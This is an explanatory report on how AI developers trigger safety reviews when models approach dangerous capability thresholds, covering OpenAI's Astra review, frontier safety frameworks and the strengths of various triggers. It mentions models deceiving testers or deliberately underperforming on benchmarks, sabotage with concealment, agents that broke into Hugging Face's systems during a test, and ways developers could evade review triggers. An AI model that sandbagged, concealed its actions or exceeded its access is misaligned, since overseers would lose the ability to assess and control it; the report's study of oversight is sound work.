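# Review triggers tied to capability milestones in AI development: how they are designed and whether they work

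## What a capability-triggered review is and where the practice began

A capability-triggered review is a check that an AI developer has promised to carry out once a model can do some specified dangerous thing, such as coaching a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers with no human help. The developer may not take the next step, whether more training, use by its own staff or sale to the public, until it has finished the review and acted on the result. Developers publish these promises in frontier safety frameworks ("frontier" means the most capable models of the day), the first of which appeared in 2023. Universities and companies had been stopping work for ethics reviews long before that, but those reviews were not triggered by what a model could do.

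OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, held a capability-triggered review in the summer of 2026. On August 7 it announced, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that an unreleased model called Astra had done so well in recent tests of hacking and programming that the company could not rule out the highest danger level in its policy, the Preparedness Framework. The episode has five parts:

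- The trigger is the event or measurement that obliges the developer to hold a review. For Astra it was a few days of internal test results.
- The threshold is the level of ability in question. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity describes a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.
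- The review is the gathering and weighing of evidence, here automated tests together with the judgement of experts.
- The decision is the finding that the developer reaches. OpenAI's first was "cannot rule out"; by September 1 it had hardened into a plain yes.
- The consequence is what the developer must then do. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and put monitors on every use of the model as an agent, training and evaluation included.

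The arrangement is a gate if the developer must complete all of this before moving on. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence behind the final decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on this set than the company's previous model and also exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and judged its new safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on September 3. Only a small group of testers got the advanced hacking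 abilities at first.

It is a fairly clean example, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the review and judged the safeguards itself. The gate also does not account for all of the delay. The company stopped some training for two weeks because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was working on a new version of the policy, though the Critical wording it applied in September was the same as in August.

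The "cannot rule out" standard is older than Astra. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections without having established that the model needed them. As Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains, the company's policy requires the higher level when a model reaches a threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under the weaker Level 2.

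### Ethics review before capability thresholds

A traditional ethics review begins when someone proposes a study. *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity* (Morton, 2021) describes how research ethics committees examine applications for research with human participants and decide whether it is ethical by agreed principles. In the United States these committees are called institutional review boards. They work under a federal regulation, the Common Rule, which turns the principles of the 1979 Belmont Report (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) into policy. The report was a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated.

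That history explains why the boards, which protect the people researchers study, mostly don't review AI. Under the Common Rule, they should not weigh "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", a clause that Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* quotes as the reason for setting up a different body. If the object of study is an algorithm, there may be no human subject, and a board will often decline to review the work.

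Stanford's alternative makes review a condition of funding, as Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe in *ESR*. Applicants for grants from a large AI institute at the university attach a short statement of the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. The institute first selects proposals on merit. A panel from fields as varied as medicine and philosophy then exchanges comments with the researchers, and the institute releases the funds when this process is complete. If the panel remains unhappy, the institute has the final say. In the first year the panel handled 41 proposals. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design, though this figure is self-reported and its 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%. Five years on, the review was still a condition of the institute's grants, according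 to Waeiss, Huang and colleagues in *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*.

Bernstein and colleagues tied the review to funding so that it would reach researchers before they had settled on data, models and methods. AI conferences also examine ethics, but only after the researchers have done the work. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that in 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, rejected one paper and accepted several others only conditionally on ethical grounds. However, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that early approval has become a box to tick for some researchers, and that committees should also look back at research afterwards.

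Companies needed a trigger that suited products, and Microsoft based its trigger on how a customer or team would use the system. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* lists three kinds of "sensitive use": those that might deny someone a consequential service such as housing, credit or medical care, those that carry a significant risk of physical, emotional or psychological harm, and those that significantly restrict human rights. An employee who spots such a case reports it, and a trained colleague gathers the facts with the company's Office of Responsible AI. Hard cases go to a working group and, if necessary, to senior leadership.

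In Microsoft's worked example, a police force wanted face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up admission to prison, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. The working group refused to support the use at traffic stops, because the technology was too immature for anyone to contain the harm from its mistakes. Because the setting was different, the group allowed a trial of the two prison uses, on condition that people kept control of the system and the customer trained its staff.

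### The trouble with general-purpose models

Reviews under Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard depend on knowing how a system will be used. The second version, which the company released publicly (Microsoft, 2022), requires a team to assess a system's impact when it defines the product and to get approval before development starts. The team must explain how the system will solve the problem behind each intended use, and reopen the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds a use, and before each new stage of release.

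Developers of a large language model have very little to write on that form, because they train the model on a broad range of text from the internet and elsewhere, and customers then find uses for it, such as drafting contracts, debugging software or asking about chemistry. No team lists advice on poisoning someone as an intended use. Microsoft does ask its teams to consider "unsupported uses", which its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* defines as reasonably foreseeable uses that the team did not design or evaluate the system for, or that the company advises against. But for a general-purpose model, the list of such uses has no obvious end, and listing conceivable misuses does not show whether the model would be any good at them.

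Microsoft's practice had shifted by the time of its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). Its reviewers were examining every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI service and every release of its own Phi models, as well as high-risk uses. A release-based trigger needs no list of uses, and it starts a review whether or not the new model can do anything its predecessor could not.

The other option is to test for the dangerous ability directly, regardless of who will use it and why. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concedes in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that capability thresholds alone may miss how people will use a system after release. A threshold for face-recognition accuracy, for example, would have given the police force the same answer for the roadside and the prison.

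### From if-then commitments to published frameworks

The new promise generally takes the form of an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, defines it in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Roughly, if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and it will delay release or further development if it needs time to build them.

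In Karnofsky's detailed example, the "tripwire" capability is an ability to advise a malicious person in conversation so well that he would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If a model has this capability, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract that advice, and must store it where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. Both protections are needed because users regularly find "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get past a model's training to refuse, and because anyone who obtains the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can remove the refusals altogether. A developer that can manage neither protection should not release the model or even keep it.

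Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous models soon and people who never expect them can sign the same commitment. The second group believes it will require little more than some testing. The commitment is presumably easiest to keep while the tripwire looks distant; when a model comes near it, somebody has to bear a real delay. Karnofsky also expects the commitment to help with planning, since a company that forecasts when its models will reach the tripwire knows when its protections must be ready.

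Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. Its safety levels are loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish policies of this kind by a summit in France the following year. Four more companies joined later.

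By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, nine specify when or how often the company must test, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven have all three, based on a cross-check of METR's lists. The other five lack at least one part of a review process that could stop a model's development.

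A clear capability threshold may not specify what a developer must do when a model reaches it. Karnofsky notes in the Carnegie Endowment primer that in 2024 Google DeepMind defined critical capability levels but left the protections for each to be decided case by case, while Anthropic and OpenAI tied specific protections to specific levels. California and the European Union have since written thresholds into their rules for developers.

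### Ethics review and safety review

Ethics reviews and safety reviews overlap but have different purposes, though people use the terms loosely for the same thing. In an ethics review, reviewers assess whether the work treats people justly, whose interests it affects and whether anyone should do it at all. In a safety review under the frontier frameworks, they assess whether a model could cause severe harm and whether the safeguards would prevent it.

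Most capability triggers serve the safety review. The dangers METR finds most often in the twelve policies are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Stanford's panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the inclusion of the people affected, unrepresentative data, and dual use (research that can serve both good and harmful ends). Of these, only dual use has an obvious counterpart in the frontier policies. Cohere and NVIDIA list unlawful discrimination among their risks, but their policies are among the three that METR records as having no capability thresholds. None of the nine policies with thresholds lists discrimination as a danger it covers.

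Capability thresholds leave out unfairness partly because they are designed for harms that grow as a model improves. Unfairness sometimes shrinks instead. The traffic-stop project failed Microsoft's review because face recognition was not accurate enough, and studies had found that it misidentified women and minorities more often. A more accurate system would have eased that concern. Other unfairness can occur at any level of capability, since a crude model can deny people loans as unjustly as an advanced one. Microsoft runs both use-based reviews and capability triggers, but a company that replaced the first with the second would stop looking for harms that don't grow with capability.

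### The stages of a model's life

A review can take place at several points in a model's development, and the frameworks are written for readers who already know these stages. In pretraining, which comes first, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it, usually over weeks or months, and picks up most of its general knowledge. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on chosen examples and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Post-training can add a lot of ability to the model as well as improve its behavior.

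Internal deployment begins when the developer's own staff or systems start using the model for practical work. This may happen long before release, or the model may never be released. Release gives outsiders access to the model, either through a service the developer controls or, for an open-weight model, through published weights that anyone can run and alter. The developer can still train the model further or connect it to new tools afterwards, sometimes under the same name.

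OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups these into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and describes a safety review that a model must pass to advance from one to the next. When safeguards are required also depends on the level of danger. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes, a model at the "High" level needs robust safeguards against misuse before release, while one at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. That is why the finding about Astra interrupted work inside the company.

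A review of measured ability can happen only after training has produced something to measure, whereas an ethics committee can meet before a study begins. When OpenAI concluded in August that it could not rule out Critical abilities, Astra was already in use for internal tests and other work. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests suggest a model is getting close to the tripwire instead of waiting for proof that it has reached it.

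## Choosing the event that sets off a review

Karnofsky's buffer works only if somebody tests the model in time, and no developer can run its most thorough tests on every model it trains. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a comparison on automated benchmarks takes days, while closer study of a model near a dangerous level of capability can take a couple of weeks. Trials in which novices attempt part of a realistic attack, with and without the model's help, may require too many people and too much money to run for every model. Developers therefore track something simpler, such as a launch date or a test score, and use it to decide when to begin the thorough tests.

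An ideal trigger would respond to every source of new ability, early enough for the developer to act, and outsiders could check that the developer had complied. No trigger in the published policies meets all three requirements.

### New versions and releases

The simplest rule is to hold a review whenever a company launches a new model. This requires no measurement, and anyone who reads the launch announcement knows that a review was due. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. The Forum also lists a planned major launch in a company's most capable product line among the signs that a training run deserves a closer look.

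For some dangers, release is a sensible time for a review. People with few resources generally need wide access to a model before they can do much harm with it, so the Forum thinks developers can address that risk close to launch. Other dangers begin before launch, because a model might already act in unexpected ways on its own, deceive its testers, or be worth stealing for a well-equipped attacker. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for the same reason that auditors should look beyond released products.

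Version numbers are a worse guide than launch dates, because a company can call a model whatever it likes. In November 2026 OpenAI published scores for how well its base models (models fresh from pretraining) predict text. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Pretraining had hardly changed between the two, though post-training had improved the models greatly. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, although the name suggests a minor update. A developer can also avoid a version-based trigger by releasing an improved model under the old name or by keeping it in-house.

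### Calendar intervals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used a calendar trigger for certain improvements because the company did "not yet have a metric" for them. Under this version, in force from May 2025, a model was due for a full assessment once "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated". Elicitation means bringing out what a model can already do, for instance with better prompts or a scaffold, software that lets the model use tools and work through a task in steps. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had allowed only three months.

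A calendar trigger covers improvements that nobody has measured, including improvements to a model whose weights have not changed. Outsiders can also check it easily if the company publishes its review dates. But the interval is the same whether it includes a breakthrough or little progress. A company can also hold a review the week before a stronger model finishes training, which leaves almost the full interval before the next review is due. Anthropic guarded against this by adding a second trigger based on the model's performance.

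### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a standard language model, a common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer picks N and D in advance, so a compute trigger can start a review before the model exists.

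The Forum reports that some developers set a compute threshold and let models below it skip the dangerous-capability assessment. They make an exception for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. The exception is needed because the number of operations used in training doesn't show what a model learned. A compute trigger also misses gains from better algorithms, which produce more capable models with the same number of operations. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz thinks these efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

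A developer could stay under a compute limit in several ways. It could train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which passes on much of the ability with a fraction of the compute. It could split the training into stages and count the compute for each separately. It could also let the finished model use more compute on each answer, which doesn't count as training.

### Effective compute

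Effective compute is an attempt to count better algorithms as well. Anthropic defined a K-fold increase as an improvement in performance equal to what the developer would get by multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K. To calculate it, the developer first fits a curve f(C) that gives the performance of the old training method at each amount of compute C. If the baseline used C₀ and the new model reaches performance s, then

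K = f⁻¹(s) / C₀

Suppose a developer doubles its compute and also finds an algorithm that needs half as much compute for the same result. The new model performs as well as the old method would have with four times the original compute, so K is 4.

Under Anthropic's policy, a model counted as "notably more capable" than the last fully assessed model, and needed a full assessment of its own, if it reached "4x or more in Effective Compute" on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks. A model could also qualify under the six-month clause. If neither condition applied, the policy required no further testing, although the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could still order it. Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month.

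Other companies chose different intervals. In its first framework, in December 2023, OpenAI called for tests at every twofold increase in effective compute. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

How often these steps occur depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold increase overall. If that took a year, a developer would reach a twofold step after 3.8 months, a fourfold step after 7.6 and a sixfold step after 9.8 (the formula is 12 × ln K / ln 9). Anthropic's six months and Google DeepMind's three would both pass before the companies reached their compute steps, so the calendar would set off most reviews. The compute step matters most when progress speeds up. If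 progress doubled in speed, which in Anthropic's example means an 81-fold increase over the same period, the fourfold step would come after 3.8 months, well before the six-month date.

That only works if the developer can measure effective compute, which Anthropic called an open research question. It planned to combine results from several datasets, such as coding and science, with a weight for each. The choices of data, weights and baseline curve can each move K above or below 4, and outsiders would find it hard to repeat the calculation. An average may also hide a large gain in one dangerous subject. And because Anthropic's definition applies to the pretrained model, it leaves out most of what post-training adds, which is why the six-month clause was necessary.

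All three companies have since rewritten these clauses. OpenAI replaced the twofold step in April 2025 with a description of the systems that need a review. In its February 2025 revision, Google DeepMind promised to regularly evaluate its most powerful models, and any model that might show an exceptional jump, but didn't give a multiple or a number of months. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 with one built around Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models as a whole. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company commits to publishing one every three to six months.

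The change is understandable because the measurement was so unreliable. But it is very hard to show that a company has failed to test regularly, whereas at least its own staff could tell if it broke a promise to test at every sixfold increase.

### Benchmark scores

A developer can also base the trigger on the model's test score instead of an estimate of compute. Any improvement that raises the score then counts, whether it comes from more compute, a better algorithm or post-training.

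METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for developers whose models are still well behind the leaders. Such a developer starts with a light set of duties, called Pre-Frontier Measures, and can keep to them while three conditions hold:

- The model scores below a chosen line on every one of a set of general benchmarks. METR's examples include MMLU (questions from many academic subjects), MATH and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The developer fills in the lines, which should be conservatively below the best scores of early 2024.
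- It also scores below a line on every one of a set of cheap tests related to dangerous abilities, such as ProtocolQA, which has questions about laboratory procedures.
- It has had no special training on chemical or biological data.

If any of these fails, the fuller Frontier Measures take effect immediately. A named person tells the chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of the organisation. The developer then runs its full evaluation on the first model to cross a threshold, on every later model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and every six months regardless. If it can't confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security matches the model's abilities, it halts frontier development.

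The thresholds for a full evaluation have to be low, because a general benchmark is only an approximate sign of danger. On ProtocolQA, METR lists scores of 79% for a human expert and 57.4% for GPT-4o, and recommends a threshold significantly below both. The developer also forecasts when it will cross the thresholds and discusses this with the auditor every three to six months, so a full evaluation should not come as a surprise. METR warns that its Frontier Measures may be inadequate for companies building the most advanced models.

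Magic, a start-up that makes coding models, adopted a trigger of this kind in 2024. If its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it would have to introduce a full system of tests for dangerous abilities before substantial further development. This threshold was not very cautious, since Magic could apparently have come close to the frontier on this test before the requirement applied. METR lists a score of 48.8% for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models of the time, on problems from April to June 2024, though the comparison is rough because the problems change over time.

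A fixed score also works as a trigger only once. After one model reaches it, its successors will too, and the benchmark eventually becomes too easy to distinguish between them. This is presumably why METR then switches to triggers based on effective compute and the calendar.

A developer that wanted to avoid a review triggered by a benchmark score would try to lower the score by testing the model without its best tools, giving it few attempts, or using a version that has not had post-training. It could also lower the score in these ways by accident. Training on the answers, the most obvious way to cheat on a benchmark, would raise the score and make the review come sooner. The Frontier Model Forum says that an unexpectedly low score may mean that the test is faulty or that the model is deliberately underperforming, and suggests that such a score may itself justify more thorough testing.

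### Perplexity

On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed a different score in an essay called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. For a passage of t tokens, x₁ to xₜ, its log-perplexity is

log PPL = −(1/t) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

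where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all t tokens. Perplexity itself, as defined in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, is e raised to this number. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0, so lower is better.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes their source as a fixed snapshot of company code, held out of the training data. The middle column below converts each score into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

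| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| about 0.68 to 0.7 (expected) | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, which Pachocki can't name in advance |

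Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's hard-to-predict abilities, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw them out. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, whereas OpenAI has tracked perplexity for years. He expects AI to do a growing share of pretraining research, and thinks this could conceivably bring many rapid advances as soon as 2027, too fast for safety research to keep up. Those advances would show up in perplexity whether people or AI systems had made them.

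OpenAI's Pachocki wants developers to have agreed on how to evaluate models in the next range, and to have tested the safety cases for them, by the time anyone first uses such a model. He also proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would not cross until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone". His example is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS notes that he set neither a first limit nor a date. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer on record as agreeing to the proposal.

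An advantage of perplexity as a review trigger is that developers can measure it throughout pretraining, before anyone has fine-tuned or used the model. In 2025, the Forum listed it among the "leading indicators" that developers may monitor during training.

Pachocki concedes that companies' scores are hard to compare because companies use different test texts and training data. Microsoft's AI chief made the same objection, according to PYMNTS. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes comparison harder. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log loss of 80. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80 longer ones, the first model scores 0.8 and the second 1.0. A developer close to a limit could move its score away from the limit by switching to longer tokens.

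This may have affected OpenAI's own graph. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer on average, later models would look worse than they were, and some of the apparent standstill between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would not be real. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible because OpenAI admits it held out only a small amount of data.

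*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* offers a way to adjust for differences in tokens and applies it to 19 models. Choosing the text is harder, because companies would need a common sample that none of them had trained on, and even that sample would favour some models over others. Pachocki himself notes that the ability to predict code is a poor way to judge GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data.

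Comparison between companies matters for a shared limit, but a review trigger inside one company does not need it. The company only needs to compare a new model with the last one it reviewed, using the same tokens and the same text. Mowshowitz also thinks the trend within one family of models matters most at first.

The omission of post-training is more serious, because it affects both uses. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, drastically increases what the model can do without reducing its perplexity. Mowshowitz says the measure misses "at least half the picture". On OpenAI's figures, a perplexity trigger would have largely missed the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, including the arrival of reasoning models. It would also give developers a reason to stop pretraining just short of the threshold and put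 the remaining computation into reinforcement learning.

A given score also doesn't correspond to a fixed level of danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki agrees that this was not clear beforehand. Some of any text is unpredictable, so scores can only fall so far, and Pachocki does not know where that floor is. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.6, but only about a sixth if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in ability near the floor, so equal steps in perplexity would be a bad way to space reviews.

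*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, by Google DeepMind researchers, raises a more mathematical objection. It proves that if a compact model of the usual design predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it predicts wrongly but with very low perplexity. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the model is right, which is a good reason not to choose between two models on perplexity alone. The objection is weaker against a review trigger based on average perplexity over a large body of code, because the existence of a misleading sequence doesn't make the average misleading.

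Even so, some AI risk specialists welcomed the proposal. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and base limits on.

### Changes in tools, access and users

A model can become more dangerous without further training by its developer, who might connect it to the internet, let customers fine-tune it, publish its weights, or give it control of important systems. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may lack a dangerous ability when tested with today's tools but have it with tools that appear later. Two models with complementary strengths may also do together what neither can do alone.

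OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to frontier models for release and to agents that substantially advance what AI can do, including important ones that only OpenAI's staff use. It also applies when OpenAI changes how it offers an existing model in a way that makes the earlier review out of date, such as by allowing fine-tuning or publishing the weights. Minor updates count too if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability.

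Anthropic goes further in its July 2026 policy, whose table of thresholds is headed "Capability or usage threshold". One row covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage with catastrophic results. A system meets this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is moderately skilled at acting alone and concealing what it does. A model that is below the threshold in a chat window might therefore cross it when used to run much of the company's research. Among the safety frameworks, this comes closest to Microsoft's practice of reopening an assessment whenever a team adds a use.

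To apply such a trigger, the developer records changes and decides which are significant. Because "significant" is open to interpretation, a company could give a model small permissions one at a time and judge each insignificant, even though together they amount to a major change. The developer's record will also be incomplete, because customers build their own tools and nobody has to report changes to an open-weight model.

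### The case for several triggers

| Trigger | Responds to | Misses | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version or release | Public launches | Internal use, unannounced updates | Keep the old name, or don't release |
| Calendar interval | Slow gains that nobody measures | Sudden jumps between dates | Hold the review just before a stronger model is ready |
| Training compute | Large runs, even before they start | Better algorithms, post-training, specialised models | Split the run, or train on a larger model's outputs |
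| Effective compute | More computation and better algorithms | Most post-training, leaps in one subject | Choose favourable data, weights or baseline |
| Benchmark score | Any gain that raises the score | Abilities outside the test, progress after the test becomes too easy | Test without good tools or enough attempts |
| Perplexity | Progress during pretraining | Reasoning and other post-training | Change the tokens or the text, or shift effort to reinforcement learning |
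| Tools, access or users | New powers for an existing model | Gains from training, tools that customers build | Make many small changes |

The triggers in this table mostly miss different cases, which is the main argument for combining them. A developer that moves its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning avoids a perplexity trigger, but its benchmark scores will rise. A developer that releases nothing is still due for a review after a set time. Combining triggers works only if any one of them is enough to start a review, as in METR's template and Anthropic's 2025 policy. If a review required two triggers at once, a developer could avoid it by staying below the threshold for either.

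The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also combines different triggers. Companies that sign it agree to run light tests at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life. The Code's examples are time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computation a model uses to produce its answers) and affordances (the model's tools and permissions). Including inference compute is useful because increasing it can make a model more capable without changing its weights. However, the Code lets companies choose the trigger points and set their values.

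Brundage and colleagues recommend timing audits by how quickly the subject of the audit changes. They propose periodic deep assessments of what changes slowly, such as a company's governance and safety culture, an extra review after a major event such as a release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of what changes daily. They also want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to expire automatically when one of those assumptions no longer holds. For example, a finding that a model is safe without internet access would expire once the model got that access.

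The drawback of using many triggers is the number of reviews. If seven triggers each led to weeks of expert testing, a large developer would never finish, and its testers would probably start to rush. The usual solution is for each trigger to start a short automated check, with the full assessment reserved for models that do unexpectedly well or suspiciously badly. Every trigger can then be fairly sensitive, because a false alarm leads to only a few days of automated testing. The risk is that the short check, which the developer generally designs and runs itself, misses a model that needs the full assessment. Brundage and colleagues would let outside auditors define the metrics instead of only confirming the company's choice.

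## Defining a capability threshold and testing whether a model has reached it

A trigger determines when a developer tests a model, but the developer also has to define the dangerous ability to test for. Most developers do this by working backwards from a catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes this method, called threat modelling, which comes from cybersecurity and national security. Analysts may start with a terrible event, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a model could help to cause it. They may also start with what models can do and ask who would misuse it. They consult specialists, simulate attacks in tabletop exercises, and study how earlier technologies spread. The resulting scenario should specify the attacker, the tasks the attacker has to complete, and the abilities that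 would make a model useful for those tasks.

Developers derive the threshold from this scenario. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and sets the threshold at the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to cause that harm. Developers also choose how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines it as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The British government's risk register classifies an event as catastrophic at 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. OpenAI deliberately set a high bar to focus attention on the worst cases.

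Aviation regulators limit risk directly by specifying an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They have long records of how aircraft fail, but AI has no comparable record. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on thresholds therefore treats capability thresholds as a compromise, because they are more closely related to the danger than the amount of training computation is, and easier to measure than the probability of disaster. Meta has tried another compromise. It lists the outcomes it wants to prevent and tests whether a model could uniquely enable a scenario that leads to one of them.

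### A biological threshold, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to prevent a small group without state support from releasing a known pathogen and killing thousands of people. OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Published papers cover much of the science, but a beginner may not know why an experiment failed. A model could contribute by providing tutoring at any time, without requiring the beginner to explain the purpose of the work.

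The relevant ability is therefore helping people who could not manage alone. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same people could do without the model. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, as its baseline, and Google DeepMind similarly uses a world without generative AI.

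Without a fixed date, every developer could truthfully say that its model adds little to what its rivals already offer, even as the total danger kept growing. The Forum calls this "risk creep". But a fixed baseline may lead a cautious developer to hold back a model when equally capable ones are already on sale with weaker safeguards.

Next, the developer needs tests that indicate whether a model has the ability. OpenAI uses questions written by specialists that cover all five stages, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work, and also tests whether the model can use tools, for example to order materials online. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI sets beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the real threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, who can decide that the model has or has not crossed the threshold,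 or that they need a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a series of attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help.

Google DeepMind designs its alert thresholds to give early warning that a model might reach a critical level before the company's next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff and, if needed, outside experts assess how close it is to the critical level and write a response plan. If they conclude that the model is still far from that level, the plan may simply be to update the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was too sensitive, but a company in a hurry could also change the threshold instead of responding to the warning.

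*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, points out that the document sets thresholds without discussing the details of the tests. The document describes what a High model does but doesn't give the score that would lead OpenAI to suspect it has one, so outsiders can't easily tell where the threshold is.

### A cyber threshold, step by step

For cybersecurity, the outcome might be an attack that disables hospitals and power stations at once. Skilled attackers are scarce, so a model could contribute by doing their work, which would let one group attack many more targets. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes such bottlenecks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. At the Critical level, it can overcome much better defences without a person guiding it.

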